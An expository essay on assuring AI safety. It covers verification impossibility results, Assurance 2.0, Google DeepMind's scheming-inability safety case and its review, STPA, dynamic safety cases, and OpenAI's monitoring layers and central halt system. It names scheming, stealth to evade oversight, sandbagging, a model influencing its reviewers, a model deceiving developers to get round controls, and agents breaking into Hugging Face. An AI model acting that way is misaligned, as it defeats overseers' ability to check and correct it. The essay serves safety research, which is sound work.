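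Hasan assumes that compliance is common, meaning that for some fixed number d and infinitely many lengths m, at least 2^(m−d) of the 2^m strings of length m comply. There are too few short programs to produce all of these compliant strings, so some must have a Kolmogorov complexity of at least m−d. Hasan proves that any fixed sound theory whose proofs a program can list has no proof, once n is large enough, of any statement of the form "x complies and K(x) exceeds n", where K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x.

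This theorem is true, and its proof is essentially Chaitin's. The program now searches for a proof of the combined statement, but a 1,000-bit program still can't print a string of complexity 2,000. Hasan then states as a corollary that no fixed verifier can certify all the compliant strings whose complexity exceeds a given bound. But to certify x, a verifier only has to prove that x complies, not anything about K(x).

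A simple policy shows that the corollary is false. Under this policy, a string x complies if its first bit is 0. Half of all strings of any length comply, so Hasan's assumption holds with d = 1, and some compliant strings are enormously complex. Yet anyone can certify any compliant string by checking its first bit, even if a billion random bits follow. A theory with basic arithmetic can prove that the first bit is 0, and although it cannot prove that the string is highly complex, no safety case needs to establish that.

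More realistic policies can work the same way. Suppose an AI agent must never pay more than £100 in a single transaction. The record of its actions may include photographs and other data that hardly compress, but an auditor only has to check the payments. In general, if a program can always determine in finite time whether a string complies, the record of its calculation amounts to a proof. Hasan's examples, such as minimum stopping distances, seem to be of this kind. For some policies, no fixed verifier could certify every compliant case, but mathematicians already knew this from the work of Gödel and Turing, and it doesn't depend on how complex the individual strings are.

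Hasan recommends that AI systems attach a proof of compliance to each output, so that a checker only has to check the proof. This is sensible, but it would not work if the corollary were true, because the program that checks the proofs is itself a fixed verifier under Hasan's formal definition.

Hasan names Vassilev's *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) as a key inspiration. Vassilev's theorem is that for any checker there is some truth it cannot confirm. A different checker may be able to confirm that truth, just as a second verifier could have a rule for the email assistant, so the theorem does not show that some truth is beyond every checker.

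### Hard in the worst case

Some questions are decidable but may take too long to answer. Yao (2025) argues in *The Alignment Trap* that checking whether an AI system is perfectly safe is coNP-complete. Roughly, a yes-or-no problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Asking whether a system is safe on every input qualifies, because a single input with a harmful response proves that the answer is no. The coNP-complete problems are the hardest in coNP. No known method solves every case of one quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

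Yao's proof turns a logic problem into a question about AI safety. The problem, which is coNP-complete, is to decide whether a formula with true-or-false variables is true for every combination of their values. Yao defines an AI system that takes one combination as input, acts safely if the formula is true for it, and acts unsafely otherwise. The system is perfectly safe exactly when the formula is always true, so a fast way to check the safety of all such systems would also be a fast way to solve every problem of this type.

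A particular system can still be easy to check. For example, the formula "(A or not A) and (B or not B)", continued in the same way for a thousand variables, has 2^1,000 combinations of truth values. It is obviously true for all of them, so the corresponding AI system is obviously safe. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites Yao's result as evidence against general guarantees of alignment, but accepts that worst-case results do not make every restricted system hard to verify.

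Researchers have verified properties of networks despite results like this. In 2017 Katz and colleagues proved that checking even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, a comparable level of difficulty. The same paper introduced Reluplex, an algorithm for doing such checks, and Yao grants that it has shown promise on specific, bounded problems. Großmann also cites another worst-case result, published by Bergsträßer and colleagues in 2026, that the problem is harder still for an idealised version of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

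Yao replies that the worst case is the one that matters for advanced AI, because a capable system with the wrong goals would search for loopholes and a single failure could be catastrophic. This is a good reason for a safety argument to cover the worst *input* a system could meet, but the theorem is about the worst *system* anyone could give a verifier, and developers have some choice about which systems they build. They can't count on avoiding systems that are hard to check, because training does not normally favour networks that are easy to check. Someone could also make a system hard to check on purpose, as Yao shows by tying harmful behaviour to a secret cryptographic key.

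Yao also claims that verification stays intractable if society tolerates a tiny failure rate, such as one in a billion. The proof supports this only when the tolerated rate is below 2^-m, so that even one bad input is too many. For a rate of one in a billion, m can be at most 29. A system with 29 true-or-false inputs has about 537 million possible inputs, and a computer can simply try them all. If m is larger, the proof no longer applies. A tester could then try several billion random inputs, which would be enough to distinguish a system that never fails from one that fails more than once in a billion. (Random inputs may of course be very different from the ones that the system meets in use.)

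Another of Yao's theorems is that safe networks are so rare that training will essentially never find one. The proof relies on the claim that a tiny change to the weights of a network that meets the minimum safety margin could push it below that minimum. But if a network's margin is above the minimum, a small enough change will keep it there, so the networks close to it are safe too. In a simulation that Yao offers as support, 0.372% of 50,000 randomly chosen policies had a hazard probability below 1%, so policies that are safe by that standard are rare, but random sampling can find them.

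Yao concludes that "safety-critical AI" is a contradiction in terms, because safety engineering requires a full list of the ways a system can fail, while people use machine learning precisely when they can't list all the rules for a task. Both halves of this argument are doubtful. The FDA approves pumps without proof that the list of hazards is complete, and people who can't list the rules for a task may still be able to list the hazards. For example, nobody can write down exactly what a defective bolt looks like, but engineers can work out what happens if a bolt-sorting network makes a mistake. Yao's argument is much stronger for an AI agent in open-ended deployment, where the hazards are about as hard to list as the rules.

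### What a general checker has to give up

Although these papers overreach, any checker for a sufficiently general class of systems does face a limit. For some of those systems, it must give a wrong answer, give no answer, or run for too long. Gumbau Mezquita describes this as a conflict between soundness (never certifying an unsafe system), completeness (certifying every safe system) and tractability (finishing in a reasonable time).

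A safety case can do without the second of these. Suppose a checker spends an hour looking for a proof that a system is safe. If it finds one, it outputs "safe", and otherwise it outputs "don't know". This checker is sound and always finishes. Now suppose the email assistant contains this checker and will send the passwords if the checker outputs "safe" and a birthday greeting if it doesn't. A sound checker can't output "safe" here, because that would make the assistant unsafe. It therefore outputs "don't know", and the assistant sends the greeting. The checker has failed to certify a harmless assistant, but that failure doesn't expose any passwords.

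A checker that outputs "don't know" for everything is sound, so soundness alone doesn't make a checker useful. It also has to certify a fair number of the systems people want to build. The impossibility theorems don't tell us how many that will be, so developers have to find out by trying. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026), which proposes 22 types of certificate for software built on language models, includes a small example. One certificate concerns how sensitive a model's numerical representation of a text is to changes. It is sound for all inputs, but it depends on a premise that held up in tests on long questions and was less reliable for short, adversarial ones.

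When a programming language's checker rejects a program, the programmer can usually fix the problem by rewriting a few lines. If a checker outputs "don't know" for a large neural network, the developer has no lines to rewrite, because training produced the weights. The developer can retrain the network and hope the new one is easier to check, or put a simpler component between the network and the outside world and prove something about that component instead.

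## The view that an argument can be complete for a limited claim

Engineers can prove that a small program blocks every payment above £100, even if nobody understands the AI agent that submits the payments. Some safety engineers think safety arguments for complex systems can work similarly. A safety case only has to support its top claim, and a developer can limit that claim to one kind of harm, one use, one version of the system and one period of time. The argument then needs to cover only what is relevant to that claim.

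Cilliers argued that every description of a complex system leaves something out. This does not rule out a complete argument for a limited claim, because the limit on payments holds for everything the agent does, including behaviour that nobody has described. It is less clear that developers can make a complete argument for the claims people most want to make about advanced AI, such as that a model will not sabotage the company using it. If they limit such a claim enough to support it, it may no longer be worth making.

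### How Assurance 2.0 works

In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby set out a method for building safety arguments. They want each step to be deductive, so that if the supporting claims are true, the claim above them must be true. Suppose the manufacturer of the infusion pump wants to show that it tested the software soundly. It might argue that it followed a good procedure, had a reliable way of telling a pass from a failure, and tested the same software that is in the pump. These claims make sound testing likely but don't guarantee it, because something else may have gone wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby would add a claim that nothing else could have spoilt the tests, and the manufacturer would need evidence for that too.

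The added claim, which they call a side claim, may well be the hardest to support. They want it in the argument anyway, so that doubts have "nowhere to hide". Early in a project, the team can enter a dummy claim, "something missing here", with no evidence behind it, as a reminder of the gap in that step. If a gap seems impossible to close, the team has to acknowledge it and give it special attention.

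The smallest claims rest on evidence, and the team has to ask whether it would see the same evidence if the claim were false. One popular measure, named after John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim, compares P(e|c), the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, with P(e|¬c), the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The weight of the evidence is

(P(e|c) − P(e|¬c)) / (P(e|c) + P(e|¬c)).

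This weight is close to 1 for strong evidence, close to 0 for weak evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. Suppose a pump alarm that is loud enough for a busy ward has a 99% chance of passing a sound test in an empty room, and an alarm that is too quiet has a 90% chance. A pass then has a weight of 0.09/1.89, or about 0.05, so the manufacturer learns almost nothing from it. If the test is on a working ward instead, and the chances are 90% and 10%, a pass has a weight of 0.8.

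The team accepts a claim once the weight of its evidence crosses a threshold. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly prefer rough judgements such as "low" and "high" to numbers, and they think even an informal comparison can reveal a badly worded claim. For example, almost any software will eventually pass 1,000 tests if testers ignore the failures along the way. The claim should be that the software passed 1,000 tests in a row and that the testers saw no other failures.

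The team then searches for defeaters and records how it dealt with each one. It can show that a defeater is mistaken, or change the system or the argument to address it. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking a separate team to write a countercase, a safety case for the opposite conclusion. That team's job is easier because it needs only one strong defeater.

Some doubts will remain, and the team has to decide whether to accept them. Small doubts add up, so if an argument rests on 20 independent claims and the team is 95% confident in each, it should be only about 36% confident that all of them are true. An argument can therefore be complete and still not give anyone enough confidence to go ahead.

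### Indefeasible but not certain

Bloomfield and Rushby want the finished argument to be indefeasible, meaning that no credible new information would overturn it. This is a lower standard than certainty. A manufacturer that measured its alarm on real wards can't rule out that all its sound meters were faulty in the same way, but its argument can still be indefeasible if it considered this and judged it too remote to matter. The argument is not indefeasible if nobody checked whether the hospital keeps patients' doors closed, because one visit to the hospital might overturn it. This is so even if the alarm is in fact loud enough to hear through a door.

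Indefeasibility is a higher standard than argument completeness, which requires answers only to known defeaters. Bloomfield and Rushby write that an argument also stops being indefeasible when there may be doubts "that we do not know about". No argument about a real system could meet this standard if it is taken literally, since there may always be a doubt that nobody has thought of. A more workable reading emphasizes the word "credible" and requires the team to search so thoroughly that a well-informed person would not expect to find another serious doubt. Reviewers can judge the quality of the search, although for a new AI model they have few past failures to check it against.

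### Proofs about a model of the world

A stricter way to support a limited claim is to prove it mathematically. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches that combine a world model, a specification and a verifier. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings, and the specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model.

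For a robot arm in a factory, the world model might include how quickly the arm can brake and how fast people walk. The specification might require the arm to be still whenever a person is within reach. The proof would cover every route a person could take at walking speed, without listing them.

The usual objection is that the proof guarantees safety only if the world model is accurate. If someone trips and falls towards the arm faster than the model allows, the arm may hit them even though the proof is correct. The model doesn't have to predict how people will move, as long as it includes everything they might do. The designers can therefore reduce the risk with a more cautious model that allows for the speed of a fall, but the arm will then have to stop when people are farther away. If the model sets no limit on how fast people can move, the designers can prove the arm safe only if it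 never moves.

A useful world model is much harder to write for an AI agent that sends emails, because the harm an email does depends on who reads it and what they do next. Nobody has a mathematical description that includes everything people might do and is still narrow enough to rule out disasters.

Ordinary software is easier to verify, because people designed the chips and programming languages it depends on. Even so, proofs about large programs can take experts years. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years.

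A proof about software comes with explicit limits. Suppose engineers prove that a program for opening image files cannot crash with a memory error on any file up to a set size. The proof covers even damaged files and files that an attacker has designed to cause a crash. The program might still crash on a larger file or display the wrong picture, but a user can read the limits and decide whether they matter.

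Proofs like this are about conventional code, so they don't make neural networks easier to verify. But engineers can surround a network with components they have proved correct, such as the program that blocks large payments.

### Models that are false but true enough

Every world model is false in some respects, and so are the simpler models that engineers use in ordinary safety cases. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) uses the philosopher Catherine Elgin's idea of a "felicitous falsehood" to explain when this is acceptable. A felicitous falsehood is a deliberately inaccurate description that helps people understand something by leaving out details that would obscure it. It must also be true enough for the decision they have to make. It differs from a useful assumption, which people adopt to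 get on with their reasoning and which may turn out to be true.

An engineer might treat the pump's battery as a tank that drains at a constant rate. Real batteries don't drain this way, but if the model's estimate of the time left is never wrong by more than two minutes, a 15-minute warning leaves at least 13 minutes. The tank model is then true enough to show that the warning is sufficient on a ward where a nurse always arrives within ten minutes, but not on one where nurses sometimes take 14.

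The engineer can agree with Cilliers that the tank model leaves something out, because she has measured the error and it is smaller than her safety margin. His main challenge is about complex systems, where he thought nobody could calculate the effect of what a model omits. Barrett and colleagues ask a team to find the simplifications in its argument and justify each one. They don't assume that the team can always calculate the effect of what it omits. If it can't justify a simplification that the argument needs, it has found a defeater.

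### Google DeepMind's claim about scheming

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for a limited claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro, its leading model at the time. Google DeepMind argued that the model was not capable of causing severe harm inside the company by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. This claim did not require showing that the model had no such aims, which would have been harder.

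According to Google DeepMind, a scheming model would need two abilities to cause severe harm. One is situational awareness, the ability to reason about itself and the setting it runs in. The other is stealth, the ability to evade oversight, at the level of the most skilled humans. Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of the two. If both claims are true, Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, and nobody has to explain how the model works or predict what it would do in a particular situation to reach that conclusion.

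The evidence that the model lacked these abilities came from tests reported in *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the company's technical report on the model. In 50 trials, the model never succeeded on 8 of the 11 tests of situational awareness. It did better on stealth, with low success rates on three of the five tests.

A team led by Barrett, which again included Bloomfield, applied Assurance 2.0 to this safety case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They praised Google DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument but found serious problems with it.

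They first questioned whether severe harm requires top human-level stealth. Two software accidents caused large losses without any stealth. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused estimated losses of at least $2 billion in the UK alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital incorrectly installed new software, which then sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

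Knight Capital is the weaker example because its losses fall short of the reviewers' definition of severe harm. Google DeepMind had not defined the term, so the reviewers set the threshold at losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Both cases were also accidents, whereas a model that planted a fault on purpose would have to keep people from noticing. But CrowdStrike's ordinary checks missed a fault that nobody was trying to hide, which suggests that a saboteur might succeed with much less than the highest level of human skill.

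The reviewers also found that the top claim was less limited than it looked. Google DeepMind wrote that the claim covered "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It did not specify whether the "model" included tools and long-term memory. It was also unclear how long the claim would stay true. The safety case depends on the models lacking certain abilities, including situational awareness, but the developer is working to give them that ability because it makes a product more useful.

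The reviewers judged that the test results moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on these particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in deployment. They also pointed out that Google DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

The reviewers held the safety case to the standard of a real deployment decision, although they could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used it for one or intended it only as research. Bloomfield helped to create Assurance 2.0, so the review is not an independent test of that method. But most of its objections do not depend on the method, including the objection that a claim about severe harm needs a definition of severe harm.

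### A trial at an imaginary robot company

Barrett and colleagues tried out their ideas on RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots share a workspace with people. The company's chief executive wants to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. Over 12 weeks, a team of four played the safety experts and the decision maker.

The team hoped to build on Google DeepMind's safety case, much as a carmaker relies on the safety documents that come with a brake controller. This did not work because Google DeepMind's claim assumed Google's own oversight, which customers do not get with the model. RobotCorp also had to prevent much smaller harms: any death, more than one casualty, or a loss of over $10 million. Barrett and colleagues think that arguments from inability will probably stop working for the most capable models in any case. They point to the stealth and situational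 awareness of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

The team found that it could not make a case for using the agent throughout the company, so it changed the claim. It limited the agent to product development and widened the system to include checks on the agent's code and physical limits on the robots that would apply whatever the software did. The new top-level claim was that the agent had a probability below 1 in 10,000 of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. The team allotted half of this probability to human malice and a quarter each to mistakes and scheming. It left malice and mistakes to separate safety cases and worked through only part of the argument about scheming in detail.

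The team could not support even the narrower claim, because nobody had built or tested the new controls. The team therefore also limited the chief executive's decision to whether to pay for developing the controls and gathering evidence about them, and left the decision about deployment for later.

The team also examined four simplifications from Google DeepMind's argument. One treated an AI's stealth as equivalent to a human's, and another treated oversight as equally effective for both. None qualified as a felicitous falsehood. Three lacked sufficient evidence and became defeaters, and the team had already replaced the fourth.

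Barrett and colleagues conclude that the method works because it led to changes in the system, the argument and the decision. The method did keep the team from approving something it could not justify. But this was a role-play with almost no real evidence, and the team never derived the figure of 1 in 10,000 from anything. The trial gives little indication of whether a company with real controls and real data could complete such an argument.

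RobotCorp's claim also had to remain true when the agent changed. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, note that traditional safety cases assume a system stays as it was when it passed its checks, but a provider may update an AI model without notice. Under RobotCorp's rules, an updated agent could propose code but could not add it to the product until the agent had passed the checks again.

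Dividing the top claim among several safety cases created another difficulty. Every possible harm has to belong to one of the cases, or each case could be complete for its own claim while all of them miss that harm. When the team compared its work with British guidance on the risk from insiders, it noticed it had not considered an agent that influences employees or one that helps an outsider get into the company's systems. The team had a rule that assigned a harm with several causes to the branch for its main cause, but it had not tested the rule on harms like these. Google DeepMind has a similar gap, since its risk categories include misuse and misalignment but not the two in combination.

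### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has criticised safety cases for encouraging confirmation bias, because people whose job is to argue that a system is safe will tend to find evidence that it is. She thinks they should try to show that it is unsafe. The review of the Nimrod disaster found the same fault in practice.

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the danger is real, and much of *Assurance 2.0* is meant to counter it. They note that good external reviewers help but usually arrive late, so they want the developer's own team to consider the opposite of each claim as it works. They also warn that excessive caution can fill a safety case with unnecessary evidence or lead people to reject good systems. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case followed Leveson's advice and set out to show that the model was not safe to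 deploy. They found problems with the definition of harm, the scope and the evidence, so her advice seems good even for people who want to keep using safety cases.

OpenAI included a similar check in its September 2026 guidelines for training. Bu Shuqing (卜) reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that another staff member must look for flaws in the safety argument, separately assess the risk, and write a dissent report. The training team has to respond. The argument then goes to senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the training run. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI must start a plan to pause all affected runs.

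These are sensible rules, but the people applying them all work for the company that wants to train the model. The guidelines also give auditors enough access to check the argument, which should help if the auditors are independent. OpenAI still treats full safety cases as an aspiration because new complexity emerges at each new level of capability. This complexity is a problem for limited claims too, since a claim established for one model may be false for the next.

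Confirmation bias can also affect how a team limits its claim. Barrett and colleagues warn of safety cases that are coherent only because they omit awkward facts or draw the system's boundary too narrowly. A developer who can't show that an agent is safe with internet access might limit the claim to use without it. That is legitimate if the developer then blocks that access. If customers will connect the agent to the internet anyway, the argument may be complete, but it doesn't cover the system they will use.

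### Can anyone finish a search for hazards?

Even an unbiased team can miss a hazard, and no one can prove that a list of hazards is complete. Leveson's answer is to make the search systematic. She and John Thomas describe a method for this, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), in their *STPA Handbook* (2018). Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them. They then draw the system as a network of controllers that give commands and receive feedback. At RobotCorp, for example, an engineer gives the coding agent a task, the agent submits code, a reviewer approves the code for installation, and the installed software moves the robot's arm.

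The analysts ask how each command could be unsafe. A controller might fail to give the command when it is needed, or give it when it is dangerous. The command might come too early, too late or in the wrong order, or stop too soon or go on too long. If the command is to install new software on the robots, someone could forget to install an urgent fix, install faulty code, install good code while an arm is moving, or stop after updating only some of the robots. A similar error to the last one happened at Knight Capital, where, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, a technician did not copy the new code to one of eight servers. Finally, the analysts work out what could cause each unsafe command, such as late or misleading feedback.

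STPA can find hazards that arise when no part has broken, which is useful for AI because a model can do harm without malfunctioning in the usual sense. It also makes the search for hazards finite, because the number of commands is limited and a reviewer can check that the analysts asked every question about each one.

But the search covers only the commands in the diagram and the losses on the list, just as a proof covers only what is in the world model. For example, RobotCorp's agent might influence its reviewers through the descriptions it attaches to its code. The analysts can add this influence to the diagram once somebody thinks of it, as the RobotCorp team did, but STPA does not guarantee that anybody will.

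One of the doubts that Barrett and colleagues left open is whether the team had identified all the remaining risks, since continued use of the agent may change employees' behavior in ways nobody can foresee. They rate this doubt as serious and write that neither more evidence nor better arguments can resolve it. A team using STPA could put the employees in the diagram and list every check they are supposed to make, but it would have to guess which checks they would still make after a year of working with an agent that is nearly always right.

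## The view that assurance should rest on monitoring and resilience

Once a company like RobotCorp has used an agent for a year, it can observe which checks its employees still make instead of guessing. If engineers now approve in ten seconds what used to take them ten minutes, managers can see this in the logs and step in before a bad update reaches a robot. Some safety researchers think complex systems in general require less effort on predicting failures and more on detecting and recovering from them.

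### Wildavsky's case for resilience

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the general argument in *Searching for Safety* (1988), where he contrasted anticipation with resilience. Anticipation means predicting and preventing dangers before they do damage. An essay on his work, *Carrying the Fire*, quotes his definition of resilience as "the capacity to cope with unanticipated dangers after they have become manifest".

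Anticipation works well when people can predict a danger and know how to counter it. A pump, for example, needs an alarm because its battery can go flat. But many serious risks, perhaps most, come as surprises. *Risks in the Modern World*, an account of Wildavsky's ideas from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, gives this as his main reason for preferring resilience. Effort spent on preventing the wrong danger is wasted, while a general capacity to recover is useful against many dangers. A hospital with spare nurses and paper forms that staff still know how to fill in can cope with a power cut, a cyberattack or a fault in the model that summarises its notes, even if nobody listed these dangers beforehand.

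This is a good answer to Cilliers, who argued that people can't tell in advance which omissions from a description will matter. The spare nurses can help even with a hazard that the description left out.

The IRGC, a Swiss-based centre for research on risk governance, similarly argues that risk assessment in engineering mostly prepares a system to withstand threats of a particular kind or intensity, whereas resilience adds the capacity to recover and adapt afterwards (IRGC, 2018). For example, a wall built for a three-metre flood does little against a four-metre one, but boats and a well-rehearsed evacuation plan are useful in both.

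Wildavsky also thought that caution can harm people. If a regulator withholds a drug until someone has proved it safe, patients who need it may die waiting, and doctors can't learn from using it. He agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. But deciding when to do so requires predicting how bad a failure could get, so his preferred strategy still depends on some anticipation.

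### What a resilient organisation can do

In the 2000s the safety researchers Erik Hollnagel, who is Danish, and David Woods, who is American, helped found resilience engineering, which studies how organisations keep working when events go beyond their plans. Hollnagel argues that an organisation must be able to respond to disturbances, monitor its own condition and its surroundings, learn from experience, and anticipate what might come next. Unlike Wildavsky, he counts anticipation as part of resilience.

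The recovery of the Fukushima Daini nuclear plant in Japan is a good example of resilience. In March 2011 a tsunami disabled the cooling of three of its four reactors. No procedure covered this. Staff inspected the damage, sent for replacement motors and cable, and planned how to reconnect the pumps. They meant to start with one reactor, but changed the order when the pressure in another began to rise faster. About 200 people then laid some nine kilometres of heavy cable by hand in little more than a day, and all four reactors were soon in a safe state.

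Their improvisation depended on one outside power line that had survived the tsunami, and on having time to act, since a reactor that has lost its cooling takes hours or days to become dangerous. At the neighbouring Fukushima Daiichi plant, which belonged to the same company, nearly all the power failed and three reactors melted down. Skilled staff there improvised too, but they had much less to work with. An organisation therefore has to arrange some of its resilience in advance, by keeping reserves and making sure that failures develop slowly enough for people to act.

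### Safety cases that change

In 2015, Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed dynamic safety cases, which make monitoring part of the safety case itself. Engineers usually write a safety case before a system enters service, so they have to predict how people will use it. Those predictions become less accurate as the system and its surroundings change. In a dynamic safety case, the team identifies the claims it is least sure of, links them to live measurements, analyses whether the data weaken the argument, and responds by changing the system or the argument.

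Suppose the safety case for the hospital's note-summarising model includes the claim that when a patient has a recorded allergy, the summary omits it at most once in 200 times. The indicator is the number of omissions that pharmacists find each week in a random sample of 400 summaries for such patients. If omissions reach the threshold of six, the hospital must switch the summaries off the same day and keep them off until the team has found the cause and revised the argument.

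If the true rate is one in 200, the pharmacists will find two omissions in an average week and six or more in only about one week in 60, so a threshold of six will rarely cause a false alarm. If an update to the model raises the rate to one in 50, they should expect eight omissions a week, and there is about a four in five chance that the count will reach six in the first week. A threshold of four would catch the change more reliably but would cause more false alarms, which staff might learn to ignore.

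The hospital learns of the problem only after it has begun. If the model writes 5,000 of these summaries a week, about 100 will omit an allergy in the first week. Doctors may catch most of the omissions by checking the original notes. But then safety depends on a claim about how often doctors check, which needs its own indicator.

Carmen Cârlan and colleagues applied the idea to advanced AI in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). They proposed a partly automated system for checking whether a safety case still fits a model's current state, and demonstrated it on an argument about a model's ability to help with cyberattacks. Such arguments can go out of date quickly, because a new tool or better prompting can give a model an ability it did not show in the developer's tests, without any change to its weights.

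A rule in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) has the same three parts as the hospital's rule. During training and testing, detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each word fragment. They pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. If the investigators find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

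The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, so an unclear case leads to a pause. This is the right default if an unnecessary pause does much less harm than a missed breach. But OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

### Indicators for self-driving cars

Engineers who work on self-driving cars have developed this approach furthest. They use safety performance indicators, a term associated with UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products. Each indicator compares a measurement with a threshold to test a claim in the safety case. For example, a manufacturer might claim that its software rarely loses track of a pedestrian for more than half a second. If the cars do so more often than the threshold allows, the claim is false, and the manufacturer can learn this before a car hits anyone. An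 indicator can also test an assumption about the surroundings, such as how often people walk on motorways.

Indicators like these give early warning, but only of problems that someone thought to measure. A count of all injuries, whatever their cause, depends much less on what someone anticipated. For the infusion pump, a record of every unexplained death might reveal the danger of air bubbles even if nobody had listed it, but only after patients had died. A developer needs both kinds of indicator, and neither gives early warning of a hazard that nobody has imagined.

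Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, build their proposals for regulating self-driving cars around this difficulty. They use "robustness" for a system's ability to cope with foreseen events and "resilience" for its ability to absorb unforeseen ones. Engineers can foresee that low sun may blind a camera, and they can add another type of sensor. A dangerous combination of weather, road layout and other people's driving may be impossible to predict. The car industry's standard ISO 21448 calls for manufacturers to argue that such unknown dangers are sufficiently unlikely, but Burton and McDermid point out that it gives no guidance on setting a numerical limit. They expect some unknown dangers always to remain.

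They also think accident rates are not enough. A car that has driven mostly on sunny motorways may have an excellent record, but that is weak evidence of how safely it would drive on city streets in snow. The roads, the software and public expectations will also change. They therefore want manufacturers to define several risk indicators when deploying a car, using the performance of similar or less automated vehicles as a baseline, and to refine the indicators with experience on the road.

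Under one British proposal, a car manufacturer would submit a safety case before first deployment, and an in-use regulator would then analyse data from the road. European rules mention a target of one hazardous event in ten million hours. A fleet of 10,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would cover that many hours in 100 days, so evidence can accumulate much faster in service than on a test track. The regulator would work with any manufacturer whose cars missed the target, but if every manufacturer's cars missed it in the same way, the regulator might conclude that the technical rules were at fault and change them.

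Burton returned to the subject in 2026 and argued that causal models can strengthen claims of completeness. A causal model describes what affects what. Rain, for example, makes a road reflective, and reflections can hide its lane markings from a camera. A manufacturer that knows all the influences on the camera can test the combinations that matter. This gives it better reason to think its tests cover the dangers than driving a long way would. But the model may omit an influence. Burton accepts that some uncertainty remains, so developers have to keep revising their assurance.

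These proposals suit cars better than general-purpose AI. Burton and McDermid limited theirs to systems that use machine learning for specific tasks in a well-defined context, and excluded artificial general intelligence because it raised too many open questions. People broadly agree on what counts as a car crash, and hours on the road are a sensible denominator for a crash rate. It is less obvious which bad outcomes to count for an agent that both writes software and answers legal questions.

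### Duties to monitor in law

The law already requires some monitoring. In the United States, a manufacturer that learns its infusion pump may have contributed to a death or serious injury generally has 30 days to report it to the FDA. The European Union's AI Act, whose duties take effect in stages, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout the systems' lifetime. They must normally report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, and sooner if someone has died or critical infrastructure has been seriously disrupted. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents without undue delay.

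California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, and 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Some incidents count even if nobody has been hurt, such as a model deceiving its developer to get round controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework explaining how its practices align with the Californian law and the European code of practice for general-purpose models.

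A report that arrives after 15 days can't stop an incident in progress, but a regulator that receives reports from every company may learn from them by noticing a pattern that no single company could see. Neither law lets reporting replace work done beforehand. The European Act requires providers of high-risk systems to assess and reduce risks before they put a system on the market, and California requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk.

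### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, combines prediction and monitoring in four layers of protection. Alignment training is supposed to make the model behave as its developers intend. Isolation limits the files, tools and networks it can reach. Blocking safeguards stop dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring finds whatever gets past the other layers so that people can intervene. If one layer fails, another is meant to prevent the harm, reduce it or raise the alarm.

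*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a report on the document by the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞, describes how the balance of safeguards changes as a model moves towards release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. When employees start using the model for real work, it may be able to reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. Isolation then protects less, so OpenAI has to rely more on alignment and monitoring. After public release, OpenAI also investigates past use, which lets it connect suspicious activity across several accounts.

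OpenAI has built a central system that can stop any research job. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, it halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The halt happens in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to write a stop function into a program. If the central system fails, the models' output stops too. This is a sensible default, since otherwise a model could keep running by disabling the system.

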